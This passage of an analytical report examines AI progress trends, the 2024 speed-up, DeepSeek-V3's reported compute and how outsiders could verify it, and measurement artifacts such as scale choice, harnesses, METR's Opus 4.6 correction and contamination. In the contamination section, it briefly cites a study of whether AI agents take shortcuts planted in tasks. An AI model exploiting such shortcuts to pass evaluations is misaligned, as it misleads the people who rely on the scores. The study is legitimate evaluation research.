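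The WeirdML V2 record is also too short to rule out a speed-up, since Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. If that year contained six evenly spaced records with a scatter of 2.5 points, the 95% interval for the earlier growth rate would be about ±8 points a year, which is more than the whole increase Epoch AI found on the ECI. The forecasts also started only in January 2025, after o1 had come out, so none of them tested whether a curve fitted before the change could predict growth after it. WeirdML V2 is therefore only weak evidence that the speed-up was uneven.

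### Did reasoning models cause the speed-up?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The October break in time horizons fits that date well. The ECI break came five months too early to match the release, and September is outside Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the break.

Much of this mismatch could come from the method. Epoch AI required its two lines to meet, so its model could not represent a sudden jump. In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted reasoning and ordinary models separately and found that reasoning models gained 14 points a year and ordinary ones 6. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher, or about nine months of progress at the ordinary rate. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the other in early February 2024. A jump in September followed by faster growth can therefore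 look like a bend in the spring, even if growth did not change until September.

One of the records behind the April date also looks wrong. The earlier analysis lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points with a release date of 24 May 2024. The later data lists a May version at 127.2 points and a September version at 132.7, so the earlier analysis probably gave the September version's score to the May release. Replacing this record with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130 in June, moves the best breakpoint only to mid-May, so this error alone doesn't explain the early date.

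Ordinary models also sped up, which counts against the reasoning explanation. In the later data, their best score rose by just 1.4 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It then rose by 10 points in less than 11 months, to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That is about 11 points a year, not far below the rate for reasoning models. The average of 6 points a year hides this speed-up because it combines both periods. Time horizons show a similar pattern. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model, had an estimated horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview, although their intervals overlap heavily.

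Reasoning models are a good explanation for the jump in autumn 2024 and probably for much of the growth since, but not for the improvement in spring and summer of that year. Developers may already have been using more reinforcement learning in ordinary models, or GPT-4 may have been so far ahead of its time that the following year looks unusually slow. Epoch AI says the division between reasoning and ordinary models isn't clear-cut, and it counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its trend for ordinary models ends just when it was rising fastest.

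The faster growth has lasted. Thirteen reasoning models set successive records up to June 2026, and their scores stayed close to a straight line. If 2024 had brought only a one-time jump in scores, growth would have returned to the old rate. OpenAI made ten of the thirteen models, so the faster growth may partly reflect one company's progress.

### A smooth curve, S-curves or easier targets

Progress might have accelerated gradually, with no sudden break. Fitting two lines to a smooth curve will still produce a break date, usually near the middle of the data. Epoch AI did not test a smooth exponential in its original breakpoint analysis. A quadratic fitted to the same 17 records has a BIC of about 48.6, compared with 47.0 for the two-line model and 50.4 for the single line (lower is better). The two-line model scores slightly better than the quadratic, but the difference is too small to rule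 out a gradual curve.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion with a different statistical model. Four shapes for the growth of ability (linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating) fitted METR's newer data about equally well, but their forecasts differed a lot. The linear curve reached a one-month time horizon in September 2028, and the quadratic reached it in November 2027. Adding older AI models to the data produced a visible kink that a single smooth curve fitted poorly. The analysis did not test a line with a breakpoint, but the kink is evidence for one.

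Another interpretation is that the fast growth will end. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) models the time horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. Each technology improves quickly, passes an inflection point and levels off. If one levels off as another takes over, their product can look exponential for years. The paper estimated that base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. On this view, the baseline after 2024 describes the steep part of one technology's curve, and the growth would need another breakthrough to continue.

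They also fitted a single S-curve, with an inflection point in June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in minutes, which gives the newest models nearly all the weight, whereas METR had fitted its curve to logarithms. METR objects that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

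The single S-curve has already failed. An S-curve reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, so an inflection in June 2025, when the best horizons were around 100 minutes, implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours. Even the low end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval, 5 hours, is above that. The two-part version is harder to test. Ge and colleagues expected it to stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten, but by May METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure the best models. The ECI showed no clear bend up to June, but that is too early to settle the matter. Ge and colleagues present their model as a plausible alternative and acknowledge that it has more parameters and that they tested it only on the data used to fit it.

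The speed-up could also be real but limited mostly to programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration rely heavily on these fields. In METR's original paper, success rates on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points, both for tidier tasks and for "messier" ones, which have more of the complications of real work. This is some evidence against a narrow effect, but the results mostly predate reasoning models, and METR scored even the messier tasks automatically. Testing this explanation properly would require benchmarks outside programming and mathematics that cover models from both before and after 2024. Epoch AI says the shortage of benchmarks with such a long range is the main limit on its study.

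## What does it show when a model outperforms its reported compute?

A model can match the capability trend and still look anomalous if its developer reports far less compute than rivals needed for the same score. An analyst can detect this only by using the compute and capability baselines together. The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It performed nearly as well as the leading American models, and its training reportedly cost about $5.6 million.

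### Combining the two baselines

Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute with one equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is capability on the original scale and F is training compute in FLOP. The value k sets how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods, including the training data. When methods improve, b rises and developers can reach the same capability with less compute.

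To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that the same developer had trained with the same methods and data. They had enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, and k averaged 0.168. They then subtracted k × ln(F) from each model's capability to get its b. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 units a year.

If compute also grows fivefold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units, for a total of 0.57. This is close to the 0.55 units a year that they measured directly. The figures suggest that compute and methods have contributed about equally, but the match is not independent confirmation, because b is whatever growth compute doesn't explain.

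Now suppose that a model scores 0.3 units (about 7 ECI points) above the value expected from its reported compute and release date. The extra compute that would produce the same gain is a factor of e^(0.3 ÷ k):

| Source of k | k | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 family | 0.12 | 12× reported |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6× reported |
| Llama family | 0.18 | 5.3× reported |
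| Llama 2 family | 0.20 | 4.5× reported |

With the average k, the model performs as if its developer had used six times the reported compute. But 0.3 units is also one year of normal improvement in methods, so we can't use the equation to distinguish hidden compute from a one-year lead in methods.

### How fast methods improve

An analyst could rule out better methods as the explanation if their normal rate of improvement were well known, but estimates differ widely. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the total efficiency gain at about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade, well below an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold.

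| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models only | 9× | 3–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, k fitted to all models at once | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Amodei | about 4× | not given |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | about 2.3× | not given |

Progress in methods is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer. The gain also depends on the size of the run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny run by modern standards, a decade of better methods may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20. The equation assumes that better methods help small and large runs equally, and Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test that.

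Differences between developers can exceed 0.3 units. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and, by outside estimates, used around a fifth of the compute, yet it scored 2.65 against Grok 4's 2.51. By the equation, GPT-5's b is therefore 0.14 + 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.41 units higher than Grok 4's, which is equivalent to more than 11 times the compute. Some of that gap may come from errors in the compute estimates. Still, an analyst who treated a gap of 0.3 units as a sign of misreporting would also have had to suspect OpenAI.

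### Checking DeepSeek-V3's figures

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to compare a count of operations with the reported hardware. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The operation count is therefore 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reports that pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Each chip must have performed about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

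The implied utilisation depends on which peak speed the analyst divides by. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* assumed the slower PCIe version of the chip and its peak for 8-bit numbers, which V3's training used for much of the arithmetic. DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) later identified the chips as the faster SXM version. It also reported about 250 billion operations per token, more than the 222 billion given by the simple formula (6 × 37 billion), because that formula omits some of the computation that relates tokens to one another.

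| Chip version and number format | Peak, operations a second | Operations per token | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe, 8-bit | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 222 billion | 23% |
| SXM, 8-bit | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 222 billion | 17% |
| SXM, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 222 billion | 35% |
| SXM, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 250 billion | 39% |

The last figure matches the 38.9% that Zhao and colleagues report. They also give a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours. None of the utilisation figures is suspiciously high. Epoch AI found it more puzzling that the run was so expensive, and attributed the low utilisation to the heavy traffic between chips that V3's design requires.

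This check would catch a careless false report, but it can't rule out a careful one. If DeepSeek had used six times as many tokens and chip-hours as it reported, the utilisation would be the same. Amodei notes that outsiders can verify the size of V3, whose parameters are public, but not the number of tokens.

### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek multiplied its chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

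| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its $5.6 million total leaves out earlier research and test runs. The total also excludes salaries and the cost of training the separate reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3. The figure is therefore the cost of repeating a successful run once the developer knows exactly what to do.

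The company's total spending was far higher. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek and its sister company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation, for trading and research as well as for AI models. Amodei puts their cost at about $1 billion. In early 2025, many people compared the $5.6 million with an American company's whole research budget, which greatly exaggerates the difference.

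### Was V3 off the trend?

Compared with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, V3 was clearly anomalous. Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, about 11 times as many as V3, according to Willison's *DeepSeek v3*, yet V3 appeared to be the stronger model. Zhao and colleagues' operation counts imply that Llama also used about ten times as much compute. In the equation, to match a model with only a tenth of the compute, a new model needs a b that is 0.39 units higher, which is about 1.3 years of progress in methods. Meta had released Llama only five months before V3, so V3 was almost a year ahead of the trend on this comparison.

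DeepSeek V3's training cost was on trend when compared with that of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei wrote that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and put it 7 to 10 months ahead of V3. If costs fall fourfold per year, a model as good as Sonnet should have cost between a third and a half as much by the time DeepSeek trained V3. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two in compute, so its expected cost was between a sixth and a quarter of Sonnet's. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost between a sixth and a fifth as much, which is within that range. Amodei counted the fall in costs up to January 2025, so he expected V3 to cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet and called it on trend at best.

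Amodei runs a competing company, gave no exact cost for Sonnet and called some of the inputs guesses. If costs fell 2.3-fold a year instead, V3 would be slightly ahead of the trend. Either way, V3 was nowhere near the tenfold anomaly that the comparison with Llama suggests. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion and guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency.

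Analysts know the training compute of open models such as Llama much better than that of secret commercial ones, so they tend to build the baseline from open models. If the most efficient developers publish the least, an open model that catches up with them will look like a breakthrough.

### Telling the explanations apart

Better methods probably explain most of V3's advantage over Llama. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model uses all its parameters for every token, while V3 uses a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a small selection of specialised parts. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, which improved its benchmark scores. Some of the company's other innovations, such as 8-bit arithmetic and faster communication between chips, save time and money but don't reduce the number of operations, so they can't explain high capability for a given number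 of FLOP. Since V3 used about a tenth of the Llama model's operations and about an eleventh of its chip-hours, nearly all the savings in chip-hours came from needing fewer operations.

Other developers can test this explanation by training small models with and without the published methods. DeepSeek tested 8-bit training this way on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and found that it reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%. Independent results would be more convincing, although small runs may understate the benefit of a method that helps mainly at large scale.

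Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student benefits from the teacher's compute, but that compute isn't counted in the student's total. DeepSeek disclosed that it distilled from its own reasoning model, R1, during V3's post-training. Distillation can require very little data. To turn V3 into the final version of R1, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning written by an earlier version of R1. If the examples are as long as Epoch AI estimates, training on them twice would take less than 0.1% of V3's pretraining compute.

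Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer used distillation. Ho and colleagues removed known distilled models from their main analysis but thought even OpenAI's o3 might be partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Adding the known distilled models back lowered their estimate of progress only from sixfold to fivefold a year.

Distillation from rivals' models has also become a political dispute. A US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek's next model probably relied on distillation from American ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot denied a similar allegation about its model Kimi K3. For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese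 documents and found that industry widely uses distillation, but noted that it cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for compute.

The best evidence would be the teacher company's records of who sent large numbers of systematic queries. A student might also share its teacher's unusual mistakes, or perform well only on the kinds of task the teacher demonstrated. Neither pattern is conclusive, because developers also train on public web pages that contain other models' outputs.

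Compute used to answer questions can produce an even larger gap. Epoch AI estimated that the main reinforcement learning stage for R1 took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 19% of V3's pretraining compute. The equation predicts a gain of 0.03 units from that much compute. But R1 performed about as well as o1, which scored 2.28 on the same scale. V3 was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 1.77 to 1.97, so the actual gain was probably between 0.3 and 0.5 units. Part of the gain came from the extra reasoning that R1 does on every question. Evaluators can measure that part by limiting the length of R1's answers and testing it again.

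DeepSeek could also have used undisclosed compute. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that compute figures were important to how the company presented itself, which gives it a motive to understate them. A run six times as large as reported would have taken 16 million chip-hours, or almost 11 months on the same 2,048 chips. Epoch AI found no evidence of this. Purchase records, electricity bills and complete training logs could settle the question, but only DeepSeek and its suppliers have most of these records.

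Finally, developers may have trained on the test questions or tuned their models to well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked for this across many models and found that scores were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers like to report. That difference could easily be chance, but it would look like a doubling of compute.

A later disclosure gives a rough idea of how accurate outside estimates are. Epoch AI had estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million. DeepSeek then published a figure of $294,000, using 512 chips (Jacobs, *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*). If the company's figure is right, a careful estimate based on a detailed paper was still more than three times the actual cost.

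### What outsiders can check

Few developers publish as much as DeepSeek did. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* surveyed the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026 and found that most gave little information about training hardware, so outsiders look for physical evidence.

Records of chip sales give a rough upper limit on compute. SemiAnalysis believed that about 20,000 of the 50,000 chips in its estimate were H800s or H100s. In the same 54 days, those 20,000 could have delivered nearly ten times the compute of V3's reported cluster, enough to cover the whole gap with Llama 3.1 405B. The limit is therefore far too high to rule out a false report.

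A model's published parameters can reveal the type of chip it was trained on. Training starts from random numbers, and different chips generate them in slightly different patterns. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) looked for traces of these starting values. Its results matched the disclosed hardware in all 24 cases where the developer had named it. DeepSeek's V3 matched Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. DeepSeek's V4 models of April 2026 matched the newer Blackwell generation, which US rules bar from export to China without a licence.

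The method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100, and it shows where training started but not how long it lasted. To estimate the number of chips, Unemployment Labs still relied on model size and the amount of training data. It calculated 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported, but a false token count would have affected this estimate too. For the larger V4 model, the plausible range was 750 to 6,000 chips.

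Power use can show whether chips are training a model or doing something else. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) summarises two experiments close to the hardware:

| Measurement | Accuracy in identifying training |
|---|---|
| Fast current probe on a chip's power cables | 97% |
| Chip's own counters, read once a second | 98.2% |
| The same counters, hardest disguised workloads | 43–87% |

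If only one workload in 100 is hidden training, a test that is 97% accurate on both hidden training and other workloads will still give about three false alarms in every four. Inspectors would also rarely get this close to another company's chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* therefore models the harder task of detecting training with a meter for the whole building. In that model, an operator could escape detection only by making the workload extremely irregular, which in small training experiments took 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only that training took place, not which model it produced.

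Total electricity use is much less informative. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that a utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but that factories, hospitals and university campuses can look the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts. At that rate, V3's 2,048 chips would have needed about 2.5 megawatts, far too little to stand out.

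Satellite images can reveal large new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. These features show how much computing a site might hold, but not whether its chips are training a model or serving users. *How to Catch a GPU* recommends combining images with power data, since a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. An operator can make the power data less useful by generating electricity on site.

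Cloud providers have better information, because they know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Those records put an upper limit on a customer's compute, and the chips' counters can help show how much of it went to training. But a customer can rent from several providers, and a company that owns its chips, as DeepSeek did for V3, leaves no such records.

Spreading a training run over several sites weakens every check based on buildings. Each cluster of 5,000 H100s could fit inside an ordinary data centre. At V3's utilisation of 39%, one such cluster would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, three times V3's reported pretraining compute, in about two months. The computing power that chips deliver per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. At that rate, a cluster with the same computing power would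 need only about 1.5 megawatts after three years.

For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of data centres. That requires knowing who can use each chip, wherever it is. No public record shows a licence for exporting Blackwell chips to China, so an estimate based on sales data alone would have counted none of the chips whose traces Unemployment Labs found in V4 as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek might have smuggled the chips into China or used them in another country, but the traces cannot be used to tell which.

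## When is a jump in scores a product of measurement or reporting?

A model can look anomalous because its compute figure is false or because its score is misleading. The score depends on the test's scale, the test conditions, the statistical analysis and what the model saw in training. Sometimes the developer tested a different version from the one it released. Any of these can put a model above the baseline without a matching gain in ability.

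### Steady progress on a curved scale

Suppose that each new model is one unit more able than the last, and that scores follow the S-curve used in the ECI with a slope of 1:

| Ability minus difficulty | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Gain in points | | 3 | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 |

A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Four equal steps from −2 to 2 logits raise the score from 12% to 88%. If five models instead improve in equal steps from −4 to 0 logits, a straight line fitted to the first three percentage scores predicts 21% for the fifth model, which actually scores 50%. An analyst working with raw percentages would report a breakthrough, but converting the scores to logits would remove the apparent jump.

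All-or-nothing scoring can have the same effect. If an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. Raising p from 50% to 90% in steps of ten points gives scores of 3%, 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 0.5. Small tests make the jump look even more sudden. When p is 30%, the true score is 0.24%, but the model would score zero on a 100-question test almost four times out of five.

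Some skills seem absent in small models and suddenly present in large ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that these "emergent abilities" can be a product of how answers are scored. Arithmetic scores for four models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family jumped with model size when every digit of a four- or five-digit answer had to be right. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same answers by how far they were from the correct ones, the scores improved smoothly with size. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

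Later experiments found sudden improvements that a change of metric does not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same body of text and tested them on 12 datasets. On four, including the MMLU exam questions, models did no better than guessing until their average error in predicting text fell to about 2.2. The threshold on MMLU remained when the researchers measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which can change gradually.

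An apparent jump may also come from luck in training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reset the last layers of a small Qwen model to random values 80 times, then trained every copy on the same mix of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, one group of copies scored close to 0% and another scored 25% or more. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so a larger model may seem to jump because it happened to land in the upper group. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes similarly abrupt and random learning in models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random starting points.

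These models are tiny by current standards, and developers can't afford to train a frontier model ten times to see how much of its performance was luck. The Qwen copies that scored near zero had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so a jump in scores may only show that a model has learned the format. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some sudden abilities but not all. Rescoring the same answers with a continuous measure is still an easy first check.

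### Is there a right scale?

Converting scores to logits assumes that logits are the right units. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals, unlike temperature, where one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale.

The ECI gets its intervals from the S-curve. With a slope of 1, an improvement from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and one from 50% to 88% counts as two. That curve is a convention, and Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues found that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fitted the data about equally well (an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve). The choice matters most near the top and bottom of a test's score range. Going from 88% to 98% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 88% on the S-curve, but only about a quarter as much on the straight line.

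Lewis concedes that a different curve would not change the overall results much, since ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. A more serious problem is the ECI's assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without this assumption, the data show which model is better but not by how much. Even a scale that perfectly measured how well models answer maths questions might not measure their mathematical ability.

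How large a jump in time horizon looks depends on the scale used to report it, even though hours are real units. Lewis finds that on METR's tasks, each additional 6 percentage points in the raw score corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The raw score rises in a fairly straight line over long stretches, while the horizon grows exponentially. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. That increase is larger in minutes than all earlier progress combined, but it is only 1.3 doublings out of a great many.

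Some findings survive any change of scale that keeps the models in the same order:

- A new model is better than all earlier ones.
- One developer reached a given score seven months after another.
- One developer moved between two given scores faster than another did.

Whether growth is linear or exponential depends on the scale used to score models. Whether the frontier has sped up also depends on the scale, because the frontier passes through each range of scores only once, so comparing its speed before and after 2024 means comparing different parts of the scale. If the rest of the field takes five months to match a model, that model's lead was five months on any scale. But a lead estimated by extending a straight line beyond the last record does depend on the scale, because past scores that form a straight line on one scale may curve on another.

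Baselines can still be useful for detection. If scores have followed a line for years and then depart from it, something has changed, whatever the units mean, though Lewis points out that the change may be in the tests.

Lewis applies this to the speed-up of 2024. Around that time, researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. In a rough calculation, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards distinguished between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's measure has a similar change in its tasks. The easiest quarter or so come mostly from one collection, and the harder ones mostly from another. Scores start to rise faster at about the point where models finish the first collection. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark with no such change, showed no speed-up.

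The argument is plausible but, as Lewis says, far from conclusive, because a real speed-up would also fit the pattern. One test would be to recalculate the ECI using only the older or only the newer benchmarks, which Lewis did not do. Another would be to look at developers who reached the same scores later. If the seam explains the faster growth, their scores should also rise faster in that part of the scale, regardless of the date or their training methods.

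### More compute per question, or a better harness

A model can score higher if it gets more compute for each question or a better harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI had a preview version of its o3 model tested on the ARC-AGI puzzles. It scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 compute limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

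Both runs used the same model, but the extra compute in the larger run raised the score by 0.81 logits. Dividing that by ARC-AGI's slope on the ECI (0.21) gives almost 4 ECI points, or about three months of progress at the recent rate. Willison (2024) notes in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. If cost rose in proportion to compute, the larger run cost about $2,900 per puzzle.

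Most of the jump still needs another explanation. GPT-4o had scored about 5% earlier that year, so even the cheaper run was a huge improvement, which ARC Prize called a "step-function increase". But OpenAI had trained the preview on ARC-AGI's public practice puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, which scored 53% on its medium setting in ARC Prize's tests. An analyst who put the preview's 87.5% on a chart of public models would have recorded an ability that customers still couldn't buy four months later.

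Harnesses can affect scores just as much. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real faults in software projects. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version, ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a later one. If each year's models use that year's best harness, the trend measures improvements in both models and harnesses.

To check whether a jump comes from measurement, evaluators can run old and new models in the same harness with the same budget, or plot scores against cost. A shared harness can underrate a new model that works best with a different one. METR therefore chooses a harness for each model using a small set of practice tasks, and afterwards checks that the model had enough tokens to finish its work. This makes METR less likely to underrate a model, but better harnesses can then add to the growth in time horizons.

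### The correction to Claude Opus 4.6

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon using a test that had become too easy, and it made a mistake in the analysis. On 20 February 2026, METR put the time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark* (2026). METR corrected the mistake on 3 March, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

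The mistake was in the regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. METR had penalised β, the steepness of each model's success curve, so all the curves came out slightly too flat. Few tasks are long enough to show where a strong model's success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate of its time horizon depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If a model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks and β is 1, its time horizon is 2 × 4 = 8 hours. If β is 0.8 and the success rate on two-hour tasks is the same, the time horizon is 2 × 4^(1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 11.3 hours.

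At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the correction removed a little over a month of apparent progress. The penalty had also made growth look slightly too fast, because it tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones.

Other reasonable choices change the result by more than the mistake did. METR's recalculations for Opus 4.6 include these:

| Analysis | Time horizon |
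|---|---|
| Original estimate | 14 h 30 min |
| Penalty corrected | 11 h 59 min |
| Model credited with success on every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Human times adjusted for noise | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, human times adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Crediting the model with more successes lowered its time horizon. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, and the fitting method could account for those failures only with a flatter curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. Counting the failures as successes made the curve steeper and the horizon shorter, so the measure is not reliable at this end of its range.

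The noise adjustment is meant to correct a selection effect. When human times are uncertain, the tasks with the longest estimates are more likely than others to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To do this, METR has to extrapolate to noise-free data, and it warns against taking the result too literally.

The private-only figure is meant to detect leaks by excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the total, which a developer could have trained on. This changes most models' horizons by only 5–10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that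 Opus 4.6 is just very good at optimisation problems, which are common in RE-Bench.

The size of the jump therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had a horizon of about 6 hours. At the 131-day doubling time, a horizon of 12 hours is more than four months ahead of that, while 7 hours 11 minutes is only about one month ahead. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

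Ordinary benchmarks can't show large gains near their ceilings. Lee notes that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, so even a much better model would have had little room to score higher.

Adding harder tasks solves the problem temporarily. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the upper limit of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. For Opus 4.6, released the following month, the upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate even after the correction.

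### Leaked questions, exam practice and loopholes

Contamination occurs when information about a test's questions or answers reaches the model during its development. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, summarises three routes. Samples from the same source can appear in both the training data and the test. Test questions can closely resemble training examples without matching them word for word. Developers can repeatedly check their model against the same hidden test and keep changes that raise the score, so the results leak information about the test.

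Searching training data for exact copies of test questions misses reworded ones. In 2023, Yang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on reworded MMLU questions, and it scored 85.9% on the benchmark, close to GPT-4's score. Testing models on new questions is a better check. In 2024, Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 problems in the style of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the leading models scored about the same on both sets.

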